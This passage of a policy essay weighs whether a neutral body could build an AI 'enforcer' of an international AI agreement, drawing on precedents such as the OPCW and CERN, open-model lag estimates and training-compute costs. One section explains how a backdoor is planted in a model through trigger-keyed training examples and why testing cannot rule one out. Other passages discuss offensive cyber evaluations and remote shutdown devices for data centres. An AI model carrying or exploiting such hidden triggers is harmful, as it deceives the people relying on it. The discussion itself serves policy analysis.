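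Hammarskjöld thought independence depended partly on who would employ the staff next. Officials on loan from a government expect to return to it, so they have a reason to please it. He welcomed some of them for their skills, but thought a secretariat would come under serious strain if more than about a third of its staff were on short-term loan. Governments also interfered with permanent staff. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans at the UN, relying mostly on inference. The Secretary-General at the time refused to dismiss people on a government's suspicion alone, or on evidence the government would not show him.

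Yet the UN had no investigators of its own and depended on governments for information about candidates. This problem would be worse for the builder of an enforcer, because it would need to screen its staff for spies, and the governments best able to help would be the ones it was supposed to police.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military and industrial sites to verify that states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The treaty contains its own version of Article 100, so the OPCW is a fair test of how well that rule protects a secretariat that monitors powerful states.

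José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states, including the United States, re-elected him by acclamation. According to Mother Jones (2002), US Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to praise his work in February 2001. By late January 2002, the United States was trying to remove him.

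*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) sets out the American case against Bustani alongside his own. The American case was mostly about management. The organisation was short of money and expected to carry out only 55 percent of the year's planned inspections. The United States also accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, and of offering his inspectors for work in Iraq against members' wishes. An American official called an attempt to dismiss his Australian deputy the last straw. Bustani replied that the members had underfunded the organisation for years and that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget for 2001.

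Bustani believed that the real reason for his removal was Iraq. In late 2001, Iraq and Libya had indicated that they wanted to join the treaty, which would have opened them to OPCW inspections, and his staff were planning a visit to Iraq. Several officials confirmed his account years later, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. John Bolton, the American official who had confronted him, still insisted that the problem was incompetence. Both explanations could be true. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reported that OPCW officials and delegates agreed at the time that Bustani was secretive and abrasive. It also reported American anger at his approaches to Iraq.

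On 21 March 2002, the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all the members. The United States then called for a special session of the treaty's parties, where a motion needed only two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions. On 22 April the session dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

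Support for removing him had grown only slightly, from 42.5 percent of those taking part in March to 49 percent in April. He would have survived both votes under the March rule and lost both under the April rule. Many European countries and India voted with the United States, while China and Russia voted against.

Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bob Rigg, who resigned from the OPCW in protest, wrote that the organization had no significant reserves and was "absolutely vulnerable" to the loss of a major contributor. Even states that had no complaint against Bustani therefore had reason to accept his removal if they wanted inspections to continue.

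Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, and won in July 2003. *Judgment No. 2232* rejects the OPCW's argument that his dismissal was a political decision that a court could not review. The judges reasoned that officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if the states that appoint an organisation's head could dismiss him at will. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani never had such a hearing. They also called the stated reasons for his dismissal extremely vague.

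The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. It did not decide whether the United States had abused its position by threatening to withhold money, because the lack of a fair procedure was enough to settle the case. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so his successor stayed in office.

The ruling confirmed that the law protects such officials' independence, but it came fifteen months too late to affect who ran the organisation. By then the United States had invaded Iraq. The price was also trivial for a group of states that wanted to remove an official. The Sun Journal reported that Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who had chaired the special session, later called the removal an "unfortunate precedent".

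Even if Bustani was a bad manager and deserved to be removed, a rival power could not be sure that was the reason. China had voted to keep him and lost. If the head of an enforcer project were removed the same way, China would have to consider that the successor might be more cautious about accusing the United States. The successor might become cautious without any instruction from Washington, so no one would have formally breached Article 100.

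### The Atomic Development Authority

The OPCW only inspects what others have built. The boldest plan for an international body that would itself build and run a dangerous technology dates from 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the State Department on how to keep other countries from building a bomb. Its co-author Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the American one. The report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

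*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a ban on atomic weapons would fail if countries kept running their own dangerous plants, subject only to inspection. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and own every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose. This would simplify detection, because the report found it far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules.

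The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, to remain the "best informed agency" and be the first to know if a new discovery made a supposedly safe activity dangerous. The same people would do much of the research and inspection. A scientist who visited a foreign reactor to give engineering advice would learn more about it than a police inspector could, and the consultants expected a body that did interesting research to attract better staff than one that only policed. If they were right, an AI monitoring agency that never built advanced systems would gradually lose the ability to recognise them.

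The consultants did not expect the Authority's neutrality to protect its plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that a UN guard could be little more than a token against the country where a plant stood. It proposes spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also give clear warning, because the country would need a year or more to turn what it had taken into enough weapons to affect a war.

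Neither protection carries over well to AI. Seized model weights can be used at once on suitable chips, so there might be no year of warning. The rule against all outside activity is also harder to apply, because data centres have many legitimate uses and a lawful data centre can carry out a forbidden training run. The proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium would ban advanced AI development anywhere else, but it would still have to distinguish forbidden training runs from legitimate computing.

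The Authority never came into being. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the proposal to the UN in June 1946, with penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before anything else, the United States wanted working controls first, and the negotiations failed. The Authority was to take over plants that the United States had already built, so it depended on the leading power's willingness to give up its lead rather than on a neutral body's ability to catch up on its own.

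### What international bodies have built since

Four later organisations did build large technical systems. The costs and staff numbers below are approximate, and the costs are not directly comparable because some are yearly budgets and others are project totals.

| Body | Start | Cost | Staff | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1954 | 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year from members | 2,700 | Germany, about a fifth |
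| Intelsat | 1964 | $200 million in planned initial capital | At first, those of the US company Comsat | United States, 61 percent |
| Test-ban monitoring network | 1996 | $130 million a year | 300 | United States, over a fifth |
| ITER | 2006 | More than €20 billion to build | 1,000 in the central organisation | European Union, about 45 percent |

CERN is the best evidence that an international body can reach a technical frontier without a superpower in charge. Twelve European states founded it, and its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. Its 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and was used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, a particle predicted almost fifty years earlier. The United States had cancelled a larger collider of its own in 1993 and helped to pay for CERN's without becoming a member. But governments could share the work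 easily because nobody expected to gain a weapon or a market by finding the particle first, and CERN's openness would have been much harder to keep if they had.

This openness had political limits. Soviet and later Russian scientists had worked with CERN for decades, and Russian institutes had supplied equipment for the collider. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status, and it ended the cooperation agreement on 30 November 2024. This affected around 500 scientists at Russian institutes, though CERN kept its links with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The staff's impartiality had no bearing on the decision, because member governments control the Council, just as member governments removed Bustani. Rules like Article 100 do not require governments to be impartial. If an enforcer's council did the same in a crisis, it would shut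 out one of the powers whose trust the system needed.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has kept rival powers working together. It grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Russia stayed in after 2022 and went on delivering parts. But the broad membership has slowed the project. Each member wanted its own industry to learn the technology, so they contribute mostly components instead of cash, and several of them make sections of the same machine. Some sections of the reactor vessel did not match closely enough to be welded together, and cooling pipes cracked. In 2006 the members planned to start the reactor in 2016. Research operations are now scheduled to begin in 2034, a delay that would be too long for any AI project.

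Intelsat was much faster because a great power led it. Eleven countries set it up in August 1964 to provide satellite communications, and in April 1965 it launched Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite in geostationary orbit. The American company Comsat managed the organisation and held 61 percent of the votes, an American manufacturer built the satellite, and NASA launched it. The other members accepted these terms because only the United States could offer them such a system soon. Permanent agreements in 1973 reduced American control, and an international staff took over the management by the end of the decade. Some researchers now suggest Intelsat as a template for an AI project, although the Soviet Union distrusted its American leadership, stayed out, and created a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

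The test-ban monitoring network comes closest to doing the detection half of an enforcer's job. A preparatory commission in Vienna has been building it since states signed a treaty against nuclear tests in 1996. The network is designed to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

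Governments accept the network in large part because its job is limited. It uses mostly well-understood instruments, all the signatories can see the data, and the staff leave it to governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. That removes most of the discretion that worried Khrushchev. The network still depends on the states it monitors, because they host the stations. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped sending data.

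None of these bodies built secret or strategic technology at the frontier without a great power in charge. CERN and ITER work at or near the frontier of civilian science and share what they learn. The test-ban network does strategic work with little secrecy and doesn't need frontier technology. Intelsat's satellites were advanced and strategically useful, but they were American.

The nearest thing to an exception is Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created by treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The technology was advanced, secret and capable of producing material for bombs, and neither superpower ran the project. But Urenco was a company backed by three NATO governments, one of which already had nuclear weapons, so it never had to win Moscow's trust. It also failed to keep its technology secret. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch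 subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme.

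## How close to the frontier an enforcer would have to be

The poor record of international bodies at building secret frontier technology matters less if an enforcer can do its work with a system some months behind the best. That depends on the task. Checking the chips and data centres a state has declared mostly requires access and measurement. Finding a project a state has hidden requires outwitting people who want to mislead the investigators. Defeating a hostile frontier system is a direct contest, which the more capable side will usually win.

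### How far behind a follower would be

Open-weight models are the best guide to how far behind the frontier a neutral fast-follower would be, because anyone can test them and any builder could start from one. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

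Four months is probably too optimistic. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. In cyber security, which matters most for an enforcer that has to fight, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the overall gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and American laboratories are making it harder to train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a state might be able to use stronger ones that its laboratories have not released.

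To see what a lag costs, it helps to convert it into work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. Then

follower's task length ÷ leader's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

and a follower four months behind handles tasks half as long. The figures for offensive hacking are different but lead to the same result. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and also a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

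The open model underlying a neutral builder's system would age while the builder inspected and adapted it, and then while the system was in use. The table assumes three months of preparation, six months of use, and a leading system that can manage 16-hour tasks.

| Lag | How it might arise | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | A new open model, used at once | 8 hours |
| 7 months | The same model after three months of preparation | 5 hours |
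| 13 months | The same system after six months of use | Under 2 hours |

A follower that handles tasks half as long as the frontier system does will still perform about as well on short tasks, and people can often break a long task into short ones. But a system that completes a task only half the time is too unreliable to justify accusing a state of cheating, so an enforcer would have to keep to tasks much shorter than the ones its system completes half the time.

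### Checking declared chips and data centres

An agreement might require states to declare their large stocks of AI chips, where they keep them and what they run on them. The enforcer would compare serial numbers with sales records, and electricity use with the declared work. Ordinary software can do much of this, and the rest divides easily into short tasks.

The success of random checks depends little on the checker's intelligence. Suppose that 1 percent of the jobs in a data centre's records are false entries that conceal forbidden work, and that the enforcer reruns 300 jobs chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, and a more capable AI system would not improve those odds. The method depends instead on whether the records cover every chip, whether the owner can predict which jobs the enforcer will choose, and whether rerunning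 a job exposes a false entry.

A state with a frontier system could use it to forge convincing records, so the enforcer should rely on sealed instruments and repeated calculations instead of judging whether the records look genuine. If the agreement provides for these, even a system 13 months behind would probably be good enough. If it does not, even a frontier system would not help the enforcer much, because the inspected state would control the evidence.

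### Finding hidden projects

A search for an undeclared project would draw on satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, customs records and the movements of engineers. A thorough investigation might take a skilled analyst weeks, longer than the 16 hours assumed for the leading system. Human analysts would therefore have to divide the work and combine the results whichever system they used. A follower would need more of the analysts' time and miss more connections, but it could still do most of the reading and sorting.

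An enforcer could also make up some of the difference by using more computing power on each question. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) to work on tasks it had failed, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain more than offsets a four-month lag. Those were hacking tasks, though, and investigations may not benefit as much. The state hiding the project could also use more computing power to conceal it.

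The hider has to avoid mistakes for as long as the project lasts, because the enforcer needs to notice only one. Even a brilliant AI system cannot run a large data centre without using electricity and giving off heat, though it could help to disguise the building or spread the work over smaller sites. A lag of four to seven months behind the frontier therefore looks tolerable for detecting hidden projects. A shortage of data would do more damage, since an enforcer without satellites or informants would have little for its system to analyse.

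A cheating state might break into any detector and delete the evidence, or plant evidence against its rival. The builder would then have to protect its system from an attacker with frontier AI, even though detection itself does not need a frontier system.

### Defeating a hostile frontier system

To disable a state's AI system, an enforcer would probably have to break into networks that the system was defending. Tests of hacking ability give some idea of how an enforcer with a less advanced system would do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks the lag was nearly seven months. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2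 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI adds that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and a follower would presumably do worse against a frontier system that was looking for it and fixing the security flaws it used.

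Weaker models can still be useful in cyberattack and defense. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. But Hugging Face was defending its own machines, which its staff could inspect and disconnect, and the published Firefox fixes revealed where the flaws were. An enforcer attacking a well-prepared state would have neither advantage, and the state could use its better system to find and repair its own flaws first.

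To deter a state, an enforcer would need a clearly stronger system than the state's, or many more chips on which to run copies of its own. If the two sides were equal, the state might reasonably expect to win about half the time, and some governments would accept those odds. A neutral builder is unlikely to have either advantage.

An agreement could make the task easier by giving the enforcer some control in advance. For example, every declared data centre might contain a device that shuts it down unless the enforcer regularly renews its permission to run. The enforcer would then have to protect those devices instead of winning a fight. This would not work on a hidden data centre, because its owner would not install the device.

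### If the agreement freezes the frontier

The frontier has been moving so far, but an agreement that restricted the scale of training, as Scher and colleagues propose, might slow or stop it, and a follower could then catch up. Others have copied some past breakthroughs quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

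If the leading laboratories stopped advancing, a shortage of chips would delay a follower but would not necessarily stop it. If a leading laboratory needs three months for a training run, a builder with a tenth of the chips needs 30 months. If distillation cut the compute required to a fifth, the builder would need six months. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute required severalfold but probably not tenfold, so a laboratory with a tenth of the compute probably cannot keep up while the leaders continue to advance.

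If the agreement banned large training runs everywhere, the builder would need an exemption, and the powers would have to accept that a third party could do what they could not. The leading laboratories might also stop giving outsiders access to their models, which would end distillation. Even under a limit on training, the laboratories could get more out of the models they already had, as the longer runs of GPT-5.3 Codex show.

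A freeze also restrains only the states that obey it. Suppose the enforcer has caught up with the frontier and one state secretly continues. If the secret project doubled its task length every four months, as in the earlier example, its task length would be 2.8 times the enforcer's after six months and eight times after a year. A hidden project would probably have fewer chips and advance more slowly. If each doubling took a year, its task length would be only 1.4 times the enforcer's after six months. The enforcer's chances in a fight would therefore depend largely on how early it found the project. It would make sense for a builder with limited money to fund detection first.

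### Starting from another developer's weights

The cheapest way to become a follower is to download an open-weight model and train it further for the enforcer's work. Companies already do this. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A builder that downloads an existing model saves more than the cost of one training run. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could do in about 17 days. But developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Epoch AI finds that two Chinese laboratories still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A builder that downloads the finished model avoids most of these experiments and needs fewer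 experienced researchers, though it must still pay to adapt and run the model.

The main drawback of starting from open weights is their origin. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Washington would have to accept an enforcer built on a Chinese company's model. A Swiss builder could start from Apertus instead, but it would then be much further behind the frontier.

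Washington would worry about a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The maker creates one by adding training examples in which the trigger leads to the hidden behaviour. The trigger might be an odd phrase, a date or the format of a serial number. An enforcer with a backdoor could detect breaches reliably for years and still overlook one company's chips.

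Testing cannot rule out a backdoor, because there are too many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences. Inspecting the weights would not rule one out either. Further training might remove a backdoor, but may leave it intact if the new examples never include the trigger. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own models, calls such tampering an unsolved research problem despite progress in identifying backdoors. It offers no evidence that any Chinese model contains one.

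A US congressional report likewise warned in November 2026 that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren finds this part of the report vague and suspects that evaluations might miss problems in any AI system. He is reassured that the American companies in the report take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, treats everything its models produce as untrusted. This works well when a model proposes a harmful action, because somebody can check the proposal and refuse it, but less well when a detector misses a breach, because there is nothing to check.

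A builder could reduce the risk by running one Chinese and one American model and investigating anything either flagged. A breach would then go unnoticed only if both models missed it. This arrangement would not suit a system that acts on its own findings. If either model could order an attack, a backdoor in one could start one, and if both had to agree, a backdoor in one could prevent any action against its maker's country.

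Developers may also stop releasing the weights of strong models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* expects national security agencies to press for an end to such releases once the models become dangerous enough, which would let the gap between open and closed models grow. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster thought in August 2026 that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. It has since moved towards control. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

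Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have released recent models with weaker hacking abilities. This would hardly affect an enforcer that only checks declarations, but one that had to defeat a hostile system would need those abilities most. No government can recall weights that the builder has already downloaded, but those weights quickly fall behind the frontier. If releases stopped and the frontier kept moving at the assumed pace, a builder that began four months behind and could not improve its model would be 16 months behind after a year. Its system would then handle tasks a sixteenth as long as those the leader's system could handle.

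### Is a fast-follower worth building?

Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a middle power gains little from building AI systems that trail just behind the frontier. If the United States withholds its best systems and those systems decide economic and military contests, a second-best system would be of little use. If the United States keeps selling access, buying it would be better than bearing the cost of development. He adds that withholding access also makes the frontier harder to follow, because outsiders cannot distil the models or learn from how they perform. Laboratories with the best AI systems can also use them to speed up their own research, so followers may fall further behind.

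Defenders of sovereign models answer that access to American systems can end suddenly. *Against Comparative Advantage* accepts that sovereign models should not compete at the frontier, and argues that access to American systems should remain the priority. It proposes sovereign models as an "always-on fallback" for when that access is severely limited. Leicht himself suggested in an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, that European allies might keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback in case the United States cut them off. In *The Moonshot* he still sees some uses for a fast-follower, but no longer thinks it would solve the problem of losing access to the frontier.

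Leicht has a good case that buying is better for a country's own use while access is open, but that half of his argument does not apply to an enforcer. A neutral builder could not rent its system from an American or Chinese company, however cheap or good it was, because that company's government could order the company to change the model or switch it off, as the loss of Fable 5 showed. The builder needs to hold the weights itself. The fallback argument is therefore stronger for an enforcer, which would have to use its own model every day, than for a country, which would use its own only when the better one was unavailable.

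The other half of Leicht's argument applies to an enforcer only when it has to fight. A system several months behind the frontier can check declared data centres and help search for hidden ones, whether or not the frontier is locked. It cannot be relied on to defeat a frontier system, and it would be even less reliable if the frontier were locked, because its builder would not know how strong the opponent was. *Against Comparative Advantage*, which defends sovereign models, also says that countries cannot accept being outmatched by adversaries with frontier AI. A country with an inferior model may still have an army and allies to protect it, but a neutral enforcer that promised to defeat any violator would have only its inferior model, unless governments agreed to do the fighting.

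## Compute, electricity and money

A neutral builder that wants neither Chinese nor American weights in its enforcer has to train a model itself, as Switzerland has done. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in two sizes, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, code and data. Apertus is probably the best evidence of what a small neutral state can build with a machine it already owns.

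### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

The supercomputer, Alps, is in Lugano and has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained the larger model on up to 4,096 of them (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025). The training data came to 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and the main run took about 6 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that run would cost about $15 million.

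The compute a training run needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations (FLOP). The team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 74 times the Apertus team's estimate.

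Alps could perform a run of that size if it had long enough. With every chip working at 35 percent of full speed:

10,752 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 4.2 years

Even this is optimistic. At its best, the Apertus run processed 723 tokens a second per chip, about a third of full speed. At that pace, 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic after allowing for interruptions and other overheads. If the larger run lost the same share of time, Alps would need about seven years, with no capacity left for the weather forecasts, climate models and other research that share the machine.

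Training a frontier system would keep getting more expensive in the meantime. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* assumes, from past trends, that the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, the leading run would cost about 33 times as much as Grok 4's after four years and about 460 times as much after seven.

### What went wrong during training

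CSCS built Alps for many kinds of research, while the largest companies run data centres used only for AI. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes running a single job on thousands of Alps chips for months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken part holds up all the others.

Sharing the machine caused some of the trouble. Other scientists were using the storage that held the training data, and their work slowed the run until engineers moved the data to faster drives. When the team checked which websites had refused permission for AI training, it sent so many requests that it set off internet providers' cyberattack alarms.

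Other faults were in the software. Heavy traffic on the internal network delayed the messages that controlled it. Linux kept copies of files in memory, taking up space the model needed. Another Linux bug kept crashing machines because the version on Alps lacked a fix made in 2022. A flaw in one of Nvidia's programs made large jobs fail almost every time they started, but engineers could not easily reproduce the failure in tests.

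The team solved these problems and made the system stable, which shows that a public institution can learn to do this work. But engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which supplied Alps, helped the team, and a builder on bad terms with its suppliers would not have had that help.

Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Something failed every few hours on Alps, so the job saved its progress every 250 steps. If 4,096 chips had a failure every three hours, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every seven minutes, assuming each chip failed at the same rate. Frontier companies have learned to train through such failures, and a new builder would have to learn to do so too.

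### How good the Swiss model is

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus and likes it, estimates that the model was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). If the length of task that a frontier system can manage doubles every four months, as in the earlier examples, a system two years behind can manage tasks a sixty-fourth as long, or 15 minutes of work when the leader can manage 16 hours.

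Ibrahim reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored well behind open-weight models of similar size on its own team's benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning, the abilities an enforcer would need most. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, however, says on its website that the model is competitive with the top open models of its size. Apertus is much better at translation than at those tasks, and the canton of Ticino uses it for confidential documents. Its skill at translation would help a detector that had to read customs records in many languages.

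Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it continues the training of the first version and is not a new model. The larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about an eighth of the original compute. It now accepts images and sound and has a mode for reasoning before it answers, but it cannot use other software in that mode, as an investigator's assistant would have to. The Zurich agency Liip found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first but was still worse than commercial models at keeping to what its sources supported. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to accuse states of cheating.

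The project was never meant to produce a frontier system. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not about competing with private companies' frontier models. The team also accepted limits that a secret project could ignore, using only public data and leaving out material whose owners had refused permission. According to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), this removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest. That seems too little to explain much of a two-year gap.

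The Apertus team trained its model from scratch but still used foreign models in the process. Coles and colleagues report that the team labelled its examples for later training with a classifier built on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team also had several open-weight models judge Apertus's answers against a charter of values. Either step could pass on another model's biases, so a suspicious government would want to inspect both steps as well as the finished weights.

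Apertus 2.0 is in training on thousands of Alps's chips, and the team plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Swiss newspaper Blick. Schlag says it will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. In May he expected it to come out in 2026, with up to ten times as many parameters as the first version at the same running cost. Developers usually achieve that with a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its parts for each token. The formula for training compute counts only the parameters used for each token.

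Even so, version 2.0 will remain far from the 2025 frontier. If all of Alps were used to train it for six months, with the same overheads as before, the machine could perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the compute used for the first version and a fourteenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

### Pooling the chips of many countries

A group of countries could do much more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 28 others published in November 2025, argues that middle powers could build frontier models together. It also argues that they must, in order to protect their sovereignty, economies, democratic values and security. It compares four strategies:

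| Strategy | Position relative to the frontier | Control over the system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can withdraw access | Low at first, but dependence continues |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support national companies | Behind, because efforts are scattered | Partial, perhaps with foreign owners | High for each country |
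| Form a multinational partnership | Can reach it | Members govern it together | Members share it |

The partnership rates best in the blueprint on everything except perhaps cost. Members would share the cost, but the blueprint doesn't give a total. The blueprint's ratings also assume that members want AI for their own economies and armies. An organization building AI for enforcement has different needs. It cannot rent a closed model from a company in a state it polices, but it could use an open model if it only had to detect breaches.

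The blueprint bases its case partly on an October 2025 count of AI chips. The United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. At 35 percent of full speed, those 79,000 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. The run would need all of them at once, but they are spread across several countries and already in use. The blueprint suggests linking data centres across borders but acknowledges that large concentrations of chips would still perform somewhat better.

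These counts come from Epoch AI's database of computing clusters. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in such clusters, because companies and governments do not announce everything they build. The database also assigns chips to the country where they are located, which may not be the owner's country. The ratio of about 14 to 1 between the United States and the other G7 members is therefore only a rough guide, and the totals are probably much too low.

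The European Union planned to add far more. The blueprint expected five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027, alongside smaller public machines such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000. If the chips were only as powerful as H100s, one gigafactory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in five and a half months. But the blueprint notes that these plans assume continued access to American companies' chips. By June 2026 Leicht was citing the gigafactories as an example of how the European Commission waters down ambitious ideas.

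The blueprint also projects that the cost of the leading training run, including hardware and electricity, will rise from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The cost of the leading cluster rises from $3 billion to about $21 billion over the same period. These figures leave out salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, while a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. They may also be too low. The blueprint projects $1.15 billion for the leading run in 2026, but its notes mention that the head of Anthropic expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by then.

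### Half a trillion dollars

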